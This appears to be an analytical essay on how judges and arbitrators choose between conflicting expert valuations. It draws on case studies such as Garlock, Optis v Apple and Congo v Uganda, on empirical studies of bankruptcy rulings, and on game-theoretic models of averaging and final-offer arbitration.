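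His other reason for rejecting the settlements was that many rested on misleading evidence. Most claimants had also breathed asbestos from other companies' products, especially pipe insulation, which affected how much blame a jury would put on Garlock. Hodges let Garlock investigate 15 closed cases in full, and in every one the claimant's side had withheld evidence of these exposures. His case-by-case list adds up to 32 exposures to other products that the claimants disclosed and 284 that they did not. In a Texas case that ended in a $1.35 million verdict, the claimant denied knowing the name of another asbestos company, although his lawyers had filed a claim against that company's compensation trust the day before.

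These 15 cases were not a random sample, as Hodges acknowledged, but Garlock also found conflicting statements in 205 others. This seems to be strong evidence that the settlements were too high, but it does not show that they were eight or ten times too high, which was the gap between the two sides.

Hodges took his figure from Garlock's expert, Charles Bates, whose method *In re Garlock Sealing Technologies, LLC* sets out in some detail. Bates estimated that a typical claimant could recover $1 million to $1.5 million from all sources, and alleged exposure to the products of 36 parties, including Garlock. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, he divided the total by 36. He then multiplied by an 8% chance of winning, the rate at which claimants had beaten Garlock in trials during the 1990s. For a claimant in one of these states, the calculation gives:

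$1 million to $1.5 million ÷ 36 × 0.08 ≈ $2,200 to $3,300

The sum would be larger in states where one defendant can be liable for what others fail to pay. Bates counted only claimants who reported contact with a Garlock product, and concluded that pending claims were worth less than $25 million and future ones less than $100 million.

Bates multiplied by the chance of winning, so doubling that chance would double the estimate, and a 64% chance would produce the claimants' lower figure of $1 billion. Nobody argued for a chance near 64%, but 8% may well be too low. Garlock rarely went to trial, and if it settled the stronger claims and fought the weaker ones, its trial record would understate a typical claimant's chance of winning. Bates tested the 8% rate and considered it reliable, and Hodges agreed.

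Hodges could still have discounted the settlements, as Fullam had done, instead of discarding them. But the claimants' experts had used only settlement data, even though they had access to Garlock's newer database. Once Hodges decided the settlement data were worthless, he had no estimate left from their side. The share of the gap was 0, the same result as under a final-offer rule, although no such rule applied.

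A different judge might have ruled the other way. In May 2013, less than eight months earlier, a Delaware bankruptcy judge considered similar arguments from Specialty Products, which sold a joint compound containing the same, less potent type of asbestos. According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Estimation of Debtors' Asbestos Liability*, the company's expert put the liability at $300 million to $575 million in present value, while the claimants' two estimates were $1.1 billion and $1.255 billion. The judge insisted on using the company's claims history and found $1.166 billion, about 0.9 of the way from the company's estimate to the highest figure.

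Stewart, Dorfman and Pritsker (2020) explain in *Valuing Litigation in Bankruptcy* that the bankruptcy code prescribes no method of estimation. Some judges value a claim at its full amount if it is more likely than not to succeed and at nothing otherwise, while others multiply the amount by the probability of success. The law allowed either approach, and Bates took the second. Under the first, claims with an 8% chance of success would have been worth nothing.

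An estimate of $125 million was apparently not enough to end the dispute. Before the ruling, Garlock had proposed a plan that offered $270 million for present and future asbestos claims. In 2016 its parent company, EnPro, announced a $480 million settlement, almost four times Hodges's estimate. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the settlement covered more, including other diseases and claims against Coltec, another EnPro subsidiary. Garlock also needed the claimants' votes, because American law lets a bankrupt company direct all future asbestos claims to a trust only if at least 75% of voting claimants approve. Garlock may have paid the extra money to win their approval and avoid an appeal, even if it still believed $125 million was right.

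### A patent fee that two courts set and a third rejected

Phone makers can't offer 4G without using other companies' patented inventions, because the shared technical standard includes them. The patent owners promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (**FRAND**) terms. Optis, an American company that owns such patents, sued Apple in London in 2019. The two could not agree on a fee, so the English courts had to set one for Apple's worldwide sales. According to the case summary in the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*, a FRAND fee is broadly what a willing patent owner and a willing buyer of the licence would agree. The fee is therefore the result of a hypothetical negotiation.

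The best available evidence was what other companies had paid for similar licences. These deals differed in length and sales volume, so both sides' accountants "unpacked" them into a rate per phone and converted that into a lump sum for Apple. According to Capacity Media's *Apple faces $700m patent licence bill in long-running UK patent dispute*, Optis wanted the court to rely on its licence with Google, which implied a much higher rate than the others. Optis claimed a fee of $7.4 billion on appeal, according to NIPC Law's *The Appeal in Optis v Apple* (2025).

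The trial judge, Marcus Smith, ruled in 2023 that unpacking was too subjective. He rejected both sides' accounting evidence and averaged the lump sums in 20 earlier licences instead. He arrived at $5.13 million a year for 11 years, or $56.43 million in total, about two cents a phone, according to AIPPI's *Optis v Apple*.

In May 2025 the Court of Appeal raised the fee to $502 million, almost nine times as much. It held that the trial judge should not have discarded the expert evidence, partly because nobody had put some of his criticisms to the experts while they were testifying. It set the fee itself instead of sending the case back for another trial. According to the law firm Bristows, the court chose 15 cents a phone, between the Google rate and the lower rates implied by the other licences. It applied this rate to Apple's past sales and, with a 10% discount, to its expected future sales.

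As a check, the court worked out how much Apple would pay in total if the owners of all the other relevant patents charged in proportion. The total was roughly $39 a phone, or about 6.3% of the average price of an Apple phone at the time, $625. The check is useful only to someone who already has some idea of what a reasonable total would be. Outsiders can't fully repeat the calculation, because the public version of Birss (2025), in *Optis Cellular Technology LLC & Ors v Apple Retail UK Ltd*, leaves out details that the court considered confidential.

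On December 2, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out both figures (McDermott, 2026, *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*). It objected mainly to the trial judge's procedure. The parties and their experts first learned of his method from a draft of his judgment, so they had no chance to point out its flaws (Inquisitr, 2026, *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee*). The Supreme Court called this a serious error and wrote that he "had set up the valuation task to fail." By contrast, the bankruptcy judge in the Colts Run case had at least worked through her spreadsheet in front of the lawyers.

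The Court of Appeal had made different mistakes. CNA's *Apple wins UK court ruling overturning $502 million patent licence award* lists three: it had wrongly relied on the Google licence, ignored the time limit for bringing lawsuits, and assumed that a patent owner is entitled to the top of a range of fair rates. It had also set the fee without rehearing the evidence. Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the justices repeatedly mentioned that the Court of Appeal had read only a fraction of the trial material.

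Mediafax's *Victorie importantă pentru Apple într-un proces de peste jumătate de miliard* adds that a court should choose the middle of a range of equally fair rates. CNA does not mention this, so it should be read with some caution. If Mediafax is right, the rule would differ from averaging the parties' proposed rates, because the court would decide which rates are fair and a party couldn't move the middle of the range merely by asking for more.

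A new judge in the High Court must now set the fee. The litigation over Optis's US patents has been just as unstable. ip fray's *Apple's Texas trial win over Optis has implications for UK Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Optis won $506 million in 2020 and $300 million after a retrial, and that Apple then won after an appeal court threw out the second award. The Court of Appeal in London had used the Texas proceedings to set a minimum for the worldwide fee.

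### Congo's claim against Uganda

The International Court of Justice in The Hague, which decides disputes between states, had more help than the other referees. In 2005 it had held Uganda responsible for invading the Democratic Republic of the Congo and occupying Ituri, a region in the northeast, during a war that lasted from 1998 to 2003. Negotiations over compensation failed, and the court appointed four neutral experts to help it assess the damage. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), it ruled on four main heads of claim:

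| Damage | Congo's claim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| To people | $4.35 billion | $225 million |
| To property | $240 million | $40 million |
| To natural resources | $1.04 billion | $60 million |
| To the economy as a whole | $5.71 billion | Nothing |

Uganda mainly argued that Congo had not proved its losses. If we treat Uganda's figure as zero, the $325 million award is a share of about 0.03 of the amount Congo claimed. The court rejected the claim for damage to the whole economy, which was about half of the total, because Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct link to Uganda's conduct.

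The largest remaining question was how many deaths Uganda had to pay for, and the neutral experts didn't settle it. Congo claimed 180,000. One of the court's experts estimated that almost five million more people had died than would have in peacetime, but that figure covered the whole war, including deaths from disease and hunger, and did not separate the deaths Uganda was responsible for from those caused by other armies and militias. The court found that the evidence supported a range of 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. It followed its expert on minerals and other resources much more closely, awarding $60 million where he had estimated about $59 million. Neutral experts seem to have been most useful when they answered the same question the court had to decide.

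The court awarded the $225 million as a "global sum", which it said it could do exceptionally when the evidence proved serious damage but did not allow a precise valuation. The sum had to fall within the range that the evidence made possible, and the court could take fairness into account. It did not multiply a number of victims by a sum for each. The award covered injuries, rape, the use of child soldiers and the displacement of civilians as well as deaths, and the court gave no separate amount for any of them. Even if all of it had been for deaths, it would have come to only $15,000 to $22,500 per person killed.

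Because war destroys records, a strict burden of proof could have left Congo with almost nothing for deaths that had certainly occurred. The court's approach avoided that result. The court also required Uganda to show that particular damage in Ituri, which it had occupied, was not its fault. The drawback is that nobody can check whether $225 million was a better answer than $100 million or $500 million. The court's judgments cannot be appealed. Uganda agreed to pay and made the first of five yearly payments of $65 million in September 2022.

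### The rulings side by side

| Ruling | Low figure | High figure | Finding | Share of the gap | Basis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California prisons, 2009 | 130% | 145% | 137.5% | 0.50 | Stated midpoint | Supreme Court upheld it |
| Owens Corning, 2005 | $2.08 billion | $11.1 billion | $7 billion | 0.55 | Between the two most trusted experts | Baseline for negotiations |
| Garlock, 2014 | $125 million | $1.3 billion | $125 million | 0 | One side's expert | $480 million settlement, with wider scope |
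| Optis v. Apple, trial, 2023 | Apple's figure not known | $7.4 billion | $56.43 million | Below 0.01 | Judge's own method | Supreme Court rejected it |
| Optis v. Apple, appeal, 2025 | Apple's figure not known | $7.4 billion | $502 million | Below 0.07 | Selected earlier licences | Supreme Court rejected it |
| Congo v. Uganda, 2022 | Treated as zero | $11.3 billion | $325 million | 0.03 | Lump sum for each type of damage | Uganda began paying |

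The shares for Optis are upper limits, because they would be lower still if Apple had proposed to pay anything at all.

A low share doesn't necessarily mean that the referee sided with the party that wanted a low number. If Optis had claimed $1 billion instead of $7.4 billion, the same award of $502 million would have been a share of about one half. The small shares for Optis and Congo may therefore reflect the size of the claims more than the courts' approach. In Owens Corning, Fullam said he had largely set both extremes aside, although the share of 0.55 makes it look as if he averaged them.

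The referees treated the gap between estimates so differently that these rulings are interesting to compare but can't show how referees usually behave. They also can't show which approach is most accurate, since the true value is unknown in nearly all of them. For example, nobody can observe the price Apple would have paid willingly. Later payments to asbestos victims could in principle test the estimates of Fullam and Hodges, but those payments depend on the trusts' rules and funds, which the estimates helped to shape.

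## What studies of many valuation rulings show

Lawyers often assume that a judge who hears two conflicting valuations will choose a figure somewhere between them. One handbook for bankruptcy lawyers predicts that the court "will probably 'cut the baby in half.'" Several law professors have tested this by collecting dozens of rulings and calculating where each judge's figure fell between the parties' figures. They mostly used American bankruptcy cases, because bankruptcy judges often value companies and property and publish many of their opinions.

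### How often judges split the difference

In *Patterns in a Complex System*, Trujillo (2005) studied cases from 1979 to 1998 in which a bankrupt company asked a judge to impose its repayment plan on creditors who had rejected it. The judge could do so only if the plan gave those creditors full value. Suppose a company owes a creditor $1 million and offers a tenth of its shares instead. The company will argue that it will be worth at least $10 million after the reorganization, and the creditor will argue that it will be worth less. In other cases the company wants a low valuation. For example, if it hopes to keep a building that secures a loan, a low value for the building reduces what it has to pay the lender.

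Trujillo found 180 valuations in 145 published opinions. A law student coded each one, and a second student recoded a substantial portion as a check. Only 62 of the valuations had usable figures for the debtor, the creditor and the court. For these, Trujillo calculated a score much like the share of the gap, except that it runs from the creditor's figure (0) to the debtor's (1) instead of from the low figure to the high one.

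Judges adopted one side's figure unchanged in 33 of the 62 rulings, choosing the creditor's about as often as the debtor's. Only two rulings landed exactly on the midpoint, and nine fell between 0.4 and 0.6 of the way from one side's figure to the other's. The common belief is therefore wrong if it means that judges usually go halfway, though they do choose some figure between the parties' proposals about half the time.

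The mean score of the 62 rulings is about 0.47, mostly because total victories for one side offset total victories for the other. The mean alone would make it look as if the rulings typically split the difference.

*Judicial Valuation Behavior* (Sharfman 2005) covers only disputes over property, such as a car, that a bankrupt person wanted to keep although it secured a loan. To keep it, the debtor had to pay the lender its value, so the debtor argued for a low figure and the lender for a high one. Sharfman collected 24 disputes in which the judge chose a figure between the two. The parties were only $700 to $11,500 apart. On average, the judges gave debtors 65.2% of the value in dispute, which is a share of the gap of about 0.35, measured up from the debtor's figure. If the 24 disputes were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so the tilt toward debtors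 is probably not due to chance.

Sharfman deliberately left out rulings that adopted one side's figure. He reasoned that a judge who does this often has no real choice, for example because the other side has offered no credible evidence, and he wanted to know what judges do when they are free to choose. His footnotes list 11 such rulings, which makes it possible to put the two studies side by side:

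| Where the judge's figure fell | Trujillo | Sharfman |
|---|---|---|
| Creditor's figure | 17 | 2 (left out) |
| Between, closer to the creditor's | 15 | 5 |
| Exact midpoint | 2 | 2 |
| Between, closer to the debtor's | 12 | 17 |
| Debtor's figure | 16 | 9 (left out) |

The studies therefore don't conflict over how often judges split the difference. Sharfman chose only rulings with compromise figures, so his sample can't show how common they are. Adding the 11 rulings back raises the debtors' average from 65% to about 70%, though his footnotes may not list every ruling he left out.

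The two samples do differ on who benefits. When Trujillo's judges compromised, debtors got about 46% of the value in dispute on average, so there was no sign of a tilt in their favor. Sharfman attributes his own result to **loss aversion**, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. A judge may feel that an extra payment hurts the debtor more than it helps the lender. This might also explain why the studies differ. Sharfman's debtors were individuals and Trujillo's were companies, and a judge may sympathize more with a person who could lose a car.

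But the judges in Sharfman's study may have been accurate. Suppose a car is really worth $10,000, the debtor says $9,000 and the lender says $12,000. An unbiased judge who gets the value exactly right gives the debtor 67% of the value in dispute, almost the same as Sharfman's average. To explain that average, lenders would only have to exaggerate about twice as much as debtors. Sharfman considers a version of this explanation, in which lenders ask for too much because they go to court often and want a reputation for toughness. He doubts it, because debtors' lawyers go to court often too. He had no independent price for the property, so his data can't show whether the judges were accurate.

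### How two experts get different values for one company

In most of Trujillo's cases, the parties' figures were fairly close. In 64 of the 80 disputes where he could compare them, the higher figure was at most about 1.7 times the lower. Valuations of whole companies can differ far more. In the Dell case, one expert's value was more than twice the other's, and the management projections alone contained more than 1,100 inputs.

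In *Validating Valuation*, Baker, Gelbach and Talley (2026) explain how two experts' estimates can differ even when both use a standard method correctly. They focus on the comparable companies method, which resembles how an estate agent prices a house from recent sales nearby. The expert finds listed companies similar to the one in dispute and divides each one's market value by its earnings to get a multiple. The expert then applies a typical multiple to the earnings of the company in dispute.

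The expert has to decide which similarities matter, how to measure them, how many companies to include and whether to use the mean or the median. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and six listed companies resemble it. The three closest in size trade at 6, 8 and 9 times earnings, and the three closest in growth trade at 10, 13 and 20 times.

| Companies used | Value by median | Value by mean |
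|---|---|---|
| Three closest in size | $800 million | $767 million |
| All six | $950 million | $1.10 billion |
| Three closest in growth | $1.30 billion | $1.43 billion |

An expert could defend any of these six values, and the highest is almost twice the lowest. The expert could also calculate all six and report only the most helpful one. Baker and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to reconstruct the calculations an expert left out, and that courts often keep expert reports under seal.

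In a working paper of the same title, Baker, Gelbach and Talley (2024) valued the freight company Landstar on a single day using 24 combinations of such choices. The highest of 24 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the lowest, compared with a gap of 3.1 when each side interviews ten experts. The comparison is rough, because valuations that share most of their choices are not independent. But trying another combination takes an expert a few minutes, whereas finding another expert takes a lawyer much longer.

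For their main test, Baker and colleagues simulated valuations for 10,000 pairings of a real listed company with a date, and compared each estimate with the company's market price. They found that the choices open to an expert were enough to produce substantial bias and large differences between valuations. They then used a statistical procedure to choose the comparison companies and their weights according to how well these predicted prices. The resulting estimates were nearly unbiased on average and varied much less.

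The simulation shows what experts could do with their freedom. *Valuation Disputes in Corporate Bankruptcy* (Ayotte and Morrison, 2018) examines what they did in 143 bankruptcy cases from 1990 onward. Many experts used the **discounted cash flow** method, which forecasts the cash a company will generate and reduces each future amount by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, because investors want a return for waiting and taking risks. When experts used this method, they disagreed about the forecasts in 74% of cases and about the discount rate in 46%.

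The discount rate matters so much because of how it enters the calculation. If a company's cash flow grows at a constant rate forever, its value is:

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

A company with cash flow of $100 million, a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5% is worth $2 billion. Raising the discount rate to 11% lowers the value by a sixth, to $1.67 billion. At 15% the company is worth $1 billion, and at 20% it is worth $667 million.

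Experts often raise the discount rate by adding a premium for risks specific to the company, and Ayotte and Morrison found judges who had approved premiums as large as ten percentage points. Finance theory gives little support for this, because an investor who owns shares in many companies can expect one company's bad luck to be offset by another's good luck, and so needs no extra return for taking those risks. In a 1999 case about the electronics maker Zenith, the judge preferred a rate of 25% to one of 17%, partly because a regulator might change its decision on broadcasting standards. If that was a real danger, the expert should have lowered the forecast of Zenith's cash flow instead. Some experts defend the premium for small companies whose owners have all their money in one business, but they rarely show that the company they are valuing fits that description. Others use the premium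 to correct for forecasts that look too optimistic.

No accepted method exists for calculating the premium, so judges have to guess. In one case an expert wanted to add five points, and the judge chose three to four. A compromise like this can be wrong even if it seems moderate. If both experts add an unjustified premium and otherwise value the company correctly, both estimates are too low, and so is every figure between them.

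Ayotte and Morrison describe errors like these as pervasive and often self-serving, but some of their evidence that the errors are self-serving is thin. They looked at experts who had valued a company by several methods and weighted some more heavily than others. The opinions revealed the favored method for 12 of these experts, and seven of the 12 had given the most weight to the valuation that best suited their client. If each had chosen between two methods by tossing a coin, six would have done so on average.

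Their reading of the cases is more convincing. They found that judges are good at catching slanted choices of comparable companies, which take little finance theory to understand. One judge noticed that an expert had applied a multiple based on the past year's earnings to a forecast of the next year's, an error worth about $86 million. Judges were much less reliable with discount rates. Some preferred whichever method brought the two experts' estimates closest together, even though that method may be less accurate.

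The choice of court can matter as much as the choice of expert. *Conflicting Values in Judicial Valuations* (Granato, 2026) compares 20 years of valuations in three settings: share appraisals in Delaware, gift and estate tax cases in the U.S. Tax Court, and bankruptcy cases in which the judge imposed a plan. Granato analyzed 52,000 pages of opinions, briefs and expert reports, partly by hand and partly with a large language model. The courts mostly relied on different finance research, precedents and expert witnesses. As a result, the same minority stake in a typical private company is worth roughly twice as much in a Delaware appraisal as for gift tax.

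A study of where rulings fall between the parties' figures could miss this difference between the courts. Suppose the parties propose $8 million and $12 million for a stake in a Delaware court, and $4 million and $6 million for the same stake in the Tax Court. If both judges choose the midpoint, the share of the gap is 0.5 in each case, although the Delaware judge has valued the stake at $10 million and the Tax Court judge at $5 million. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because Delaware's statute requires "fair value" while the tax rule uses the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. But Granato thinks the Tax Court's low valuations fit poorly with the leading accounts of what gift and estate taxes are for.

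### When courts began to accept market prices

In the 1980s, bankruptcy judges generally refused to treat market prices as evidence of what a bankrupt company was worth. As late as 2003, a judge in Delaware objected that the "taint" of bankruptcy would make the market undervalue the company. *Bankruptcy's Turn to Market Value* (Roe and Simkovic, 2025) describes how this changed. Courts became willing to sell whole companies, investors with enough money to buy them became more common, and judges came to presume that the market price was correct.

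They argue that this takes away much of the reason to propose an extreme figure. Suppose a company is worth $250 million, and its senior creditors, whom it must pay first, have claims of $100 million. The senior creditors would like the judge to value the company at $70 million, because they could then take all of it and get $150 million more than they are owed. If the judge is willing to look at the market, the junior creditors can find someone who will pay more than $100 million, and the senior creditors will get only their $100 million. The same approach works against junior creditors who claim the company is worth $400 million, because the judge can invite them to buy it at that price.

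Roe and Simkovic collected 57 disputes over the value of bankrupt companies to see whether disagreement had narrowed. For each dispute, they divided the difference between the highest and lowest proposals by the average of the two. This spread averaged 78% in disputes from 1980 to 1999 and 50% in those from 2000 to 2022. At a spread of 78%, the highest proposal is about 2.3 times the lowest, and at 50% it is about 1.7 times.

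This seems to contradict Trujillo, who found that parties moved further apart over time. His measure of distance is exactly half of Roe and Simkovic's, and on their scale the average spread in his cases rose from about 29% in 1982 to 62% in 1998. But his data stop there, just before the period in which Roe and Simkovic found less disagreement, so the gap may have widened until the late 1990s and then narrowed. The samples also differ, since Trujillo included individual assets and Roe and Simkovic counted only companies that someone had valued at more than $10 million in 2022 dollars.

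Trujillo noticed that judges were also becoming slightly less likely to adopt one side's figure as the parties' figures moved apart. He suggests the two trends reinforce each other, because an extreme figure helps a party more if the judge is going to split the difference. The change in the judges' behavior is uncertain, because he had fewer than four usable rulings a year and the yearly percentages jump between 0 and 100.

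It is also unclear how much of the later narrowing came from market prices. Much else changed in bankruptcy over these four decades, and the later disputes involved larger companies, which may have had more information available about them. Roe and Simkovic report that the trend remains after they control for size. They also found that the gap between buying and selling prices for the shares of distressed companies had shrunk, as one would expect if such companies had become easier to value, but it shrank for healthy companies too. Their explanation makes sense and is consistent with the data, but with only 57 disputes, one can't separate the effect of market prices from that of the other changes.

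Less disagreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy. If a company is sold in a hurry, or its most likely buyers are also short of money, both sides may accept a price that is too low. Ayotte and Morrison still advise judges to prefer market evidence where it exists, because they find offers from market participants more convincing than estimates made afterwards by people with a stake in the case.

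### What published rulings leave out

Most disputes never reach a ruling, and the ones that do are unlikely to be typical. Trials are expensive, so if both sides expected the judge to choose the midpoint, they would do better to settle for it. The cases left for judges would be those whose outcome was hard to predict, for example because of a flaw that might discredit one expert's report. In such cases a judge might well adopt the other side's figure. The shortage of midpoints in Trujillo's data is therefore compatible with most valuation disputes ending near the midpoint in unpublished settlements.

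Selection can also distort trends. Roe and Simkovic note that if companies that are easy to value now tend to be sold or settle, the remaining disputes should be harder, and disagreement must have narrowed by more than their figures suggest. If courts instead tend to sell the companies that are hard to value, the narrowing may not be real. Roe and Simkovic could find fewer than sixty full disputes, although there had been hundreds of large bankruptcies.

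Judges also decide which of their opinions to publish. Trujillo concedes that they may avoid splitting the difference in published opinions, which other judges will read, but still do it in unpublished ones. This matters a lot for predicting how an ordinary dispute will end, but less for Trujillo's main purpose, which was to learn what judges tell each other and the lawyers who appear before them.

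Even in published opinions, judges often explain little about how they reached their figures. Granato found the reasoning of bankruptcy courts too vague to reconstruct systematically, which he attributes to pressure to be quick and flexible. This makes compromise figures as hard to interpret as Barbier's 4.0 million barrels. If two experts disagree about four equally important inputs, a judge who accepts two from each will arrive at the midpoint without averaging any of them. Researchers who record only the final figure could not distinguish this ruling from one in which the judge averaged the two totals.

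Collecting more rulings doesn't show whether judges are accurate, because researchers still don't know the true values. It may not even be clear what a true value would be. Analysis Group quotes a court that regarded a company's value as a range of reasonable values, from which the judge has to pick one. On that view, several different findings in the same case could all be correct.

Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by testing methods on companies whose market value is public, and they think courts could do the same. A judge could require each expert to apply their method to listed companies not used to develop it and report how far the estimates were from the actual prices. The judge would then give more or all of the weight to the method with the smaller error. Experts might respond by picking the statistical model that favors their client, instead of the comparison companies that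 do, but a model chosen only for that reason would probably do worse on the test. The approach requires many similar quantities with known values, and the stock market provides thousands. It also assumes that the court wants the market price. A judge valuing a private company or a controlling stake would still need to decide how much to add to or subtract from the estimate, and the test would not show whether that adjustment was right.

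## Models of how experts and referees respond to each other

The parties in these disputes chose their figures with some idea of how the judge would react. If judges had followed a different rule, the parties would probably have proposed different figures, so we can't tell from counts of past rulings how well another rule would work. Economists study this with simplified models in which each side knows how the referee decides and picks the figure that serves it best. They look for an **equilibrium**, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

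### When the referee averages

Suppose a company is really worth 100, and the referee always awards the midpoint of the two experts' figures. Suppose also that no expert could credibly defend a figure below 60 or above 140. The awards are then:

| | Buyer's expert says 100 | Buyer's expert says 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's expert says 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Seller's expert says 140 | 120 | 100 |

Each side does better by exaggerating as far as it can, whatever the other side's expert says, because each unit of exaggeration moves the award half a unit in its favor. The seller therefore claims 140 and the buyer claims 60. The award is 100, the same as if both experts had been honest, but if only one side were honest, it would lose 20. Casey and Simon-Kerr object to this penalty on honesty.

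The exaggerations cancel here only because both limits are 40 away from the truth. If the seller's expert could defend 200, the award would be 130. Lopsided limits are probably common, since many quantities can't fall below zero but have no obvious ceiling. The problem is even worse if the limits don't depend on the truth. If the experts can defend 60 and 140 whether the company is worth 80 or 120, the referee awards 100 in both cases and learns nothing from either expert.

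Few of the judges in Trujillo's study averaged this mechanically. But any referee who gives each side's figure a fixed weight creates a weaker version of the same incentive, and lawyers may expect averaging even if it is rare. New York Business Divorce's *Too Much Spin on the Numbers* (2025) quotes a New York judge who found both experts too aggressive and wrote that the truth was "somewhere in the middle," as it often is with such experts.

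Referees can also check the figures. Suppose this one takes the midpoint unless she catches exactly one side exaggerating, in which case she adopts the other side's figure. Her chance of catching an expert rises steadily, from zero for an honest figure to certainty for one that is 80 away from the truth. If the seller's expert exaggerates by x, the average award changes by:

½ × x × (1 − x/80)

This is largest at x = 40, whatever the buyer does, and the same calculation applies to the buyer. If the referee were twice as good at catching exaggerations, so that she was certain to catch one of 40, both sides would exaggerate by 20. Better checking therefore reduces exaggeration but does not end it, because the referee will hardly ever notice a very small exaggeration.

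Checking also makes the award depend partly on luck. When both sides exaggerate by 40, half the time she catches exactly one of them and awards 60 or 140, whereas plain averaging would always award 100. But a side that is honest while the other exaggerates loses only 10 on average with checking, instead of 20 with plain averaging.

Yee (2008), in *Dueling experts and imperfect verification*, modelled a judge who sometimes mistakes good evidence for bad, or bad for good. In equilibrium, an expert who has good evidence for the client's side presents it, and an expert who has none presents bad evidence. The experts therefore always contradict each other, even though one of them is giving the judge whatever good evidence exists. If this is roughly right, sharp disagreement doesn't show that neither expert has anything useful to say.

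Yee found that the accuracy of verdicts depends on how persuasive the experts are with good evidence and how well the judge can recognize it. In a simplified version that shows the judge's role, one expert has good evidence, the other has bad, and the judge classifies each correctly 80% of the time. She gets both right in 64% of cases. In another 32%, she gets one wrong, so the two look equally good or equally bad. If she then tosses a coin, she is right in half of those cases, which brings her total to 80%, the same as her accuracy on a single piece of evidence.

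### When the referee must choose one figure

Under a final-offer rule, proposing an extreme figure is risky because the referee may choose the other side's figure. Henry Farber analysed this in 1980. *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) treats it as a game in which the referee chooses the offer closer to the award she considers fair. In this game, the parties don't know what that award is, but they know how likely each possibility is, and each cares only about the average award.

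Call the low offer L, the high offer H and their midpoint s. The referee chooses L if her own figure is below s. If F(s) is the probability of that, the average award is:

L × F(s) + H × (1 − F(s))

Suppose the seller raises H by one small unit. The seller gains that unit whenever the referee chooses H, which has probability 1 − F(s). But s rises by half a unit, so the referee becomes slightly more likely to choose L. If f(s) is the probability density of her figure at s, this costs the seller ½ × f(s) × (H − L) on average. At the seller's best offer, the gain and the cost are equal:

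1 − F(s) = ½ × f(s) × (H − L)

The same reasoning for the buyer gives:

F(s) = ½ × f(s) × (H − L)

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(s) must equal 1 − F(s), and both must be one half. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median, m, of the referee's possible figures. Putting one half back into either equation gives H − L = 1/f(m), so the offers are:

m ± 1/(2f(m))

If the referee's figure follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then f(m) is 1/(σ√(2π)), and the offers are about 2.5σ apart. With a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the buyer offers about 75 and the seller about 125. The next table shows what happens if the buyer stays at 75 and the seller makes a different offer.

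| Seller's offer | Chance that the referee chooses it | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 69% | 95.7 |
| 115 | 60% | 98.9 |
| 125 | 50% | 100.0 |
| 135 | 40% | 99.1 |
| 145 | 31% | 96.6 |

The rule limits exaggeration, but the offers don't converge. The gap between them depends on how unpredictable the referee is, not directly on how uncertain the true value is. If the parties know that a referee tends to undervalue companies, they will make offers on either side of her low estimate.

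A risk-averse party also does worse on average. A seller who is very afraid of losing might offer 115, which raises the chance of winning to 60% but lowers the average award. This could matter when a small firm faces a large one that goes to arbitration every year.

In this model, a final-offer rule makes awards more variable than they would be if the referee announced her own figure. Her figure has a standard deviation of 20, while the award under the rule is always about 25 above or below the median. About 79% of the time, her figure lies between the two offers, so she has to award an amount she considers too high or too low. Sharfman expects the rule to make awards less variable, which makes more sense if the alternative is a referee whom extreme claims can sway.

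The formula gives an equilibrium only under certain conditions. Suppose the referee will almost certainly favor either 90 or 110, so that f(100) is only 0.01. The formula then gives offers of 50 and 150, but the seller could drop to 120, which is closer than 50 to both of the referee's likely figures, and win nearly every time. The two offers are therefore not an equilibrium. Brams and Merrill worked out when an equilibrium exists.

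The result also depends on how the referee chooses. The reply *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"* used a different model of the arbitrator and judged the rule "very effective". Brams and Merrill later proposed a variant that makes the offers converge. In this variant, as Armstrong (2004) explains, the referee chooses the closer offer if her own figure lies between the two, and otherwise awards her own figure. A seller who makes a modest offer therefore loses nothing when the referee turns out to be generous. If both sides care only about the average award, they end up making the same offer.

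### When both sides have the same evidence

In the final-offer model, the referee forms a view without help from the experts, but a court more often has to judge between two interpretations that it couldn't have produced itself. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) modelled this situation in *Adversarial Decision-Making*. They assume that the court already has all the evidence and that each side proposes a statistical model to explain it. The court prefers the model under which the evidence is more likely.

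If the court can always tell which model is better, both sides propose the best one. Any side that shaded its interpretation would lose to an opponent who shaded slightly less. But people are not that perceptive. Froeb and colleagues mention the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that the smallest change in odds people can ordinarily notice is from even to about 5 to 4. In the more realistic version, the court measures each model's likelihood with some error, and the seller's chance of winning is:

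(seller's likelihood)^λ / [(seller's likelihood)^λ + (buyer's likelihood)^λ]

Here λ measures how reliably the court picks the better interpretation. At zero, the court picks either one with equal probability, and as λ grows it approaches the perfect court. Both sides now slant their interpretations, because the worse one sometimes wins.

Their more surprising result is that the errors need not cancel, and the average award is biased toward the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. Suppose the best interpretation gives 100. The buyer proposes 90, with a model nine-tenths as likely as the best one, and the seller proposes 150, with a model four-tenths as likely. If λ is 1, the seller wins only 31% of the time, but the average award is about 108. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not an equilibrium. The bias arises when credibility falls more slowly in one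 direction than in the other, so that one side can exaggerate more for the same loss of credibility. It shrinks as the court becomes more sensitive to differences in likelihood or the evidence grows.

The result is the same if the court averages the two figures, weighting each by its credibility, instead of choosing one. So a careful referee who weights the experts by how convincing they are may still end up too close to the more extreme one.

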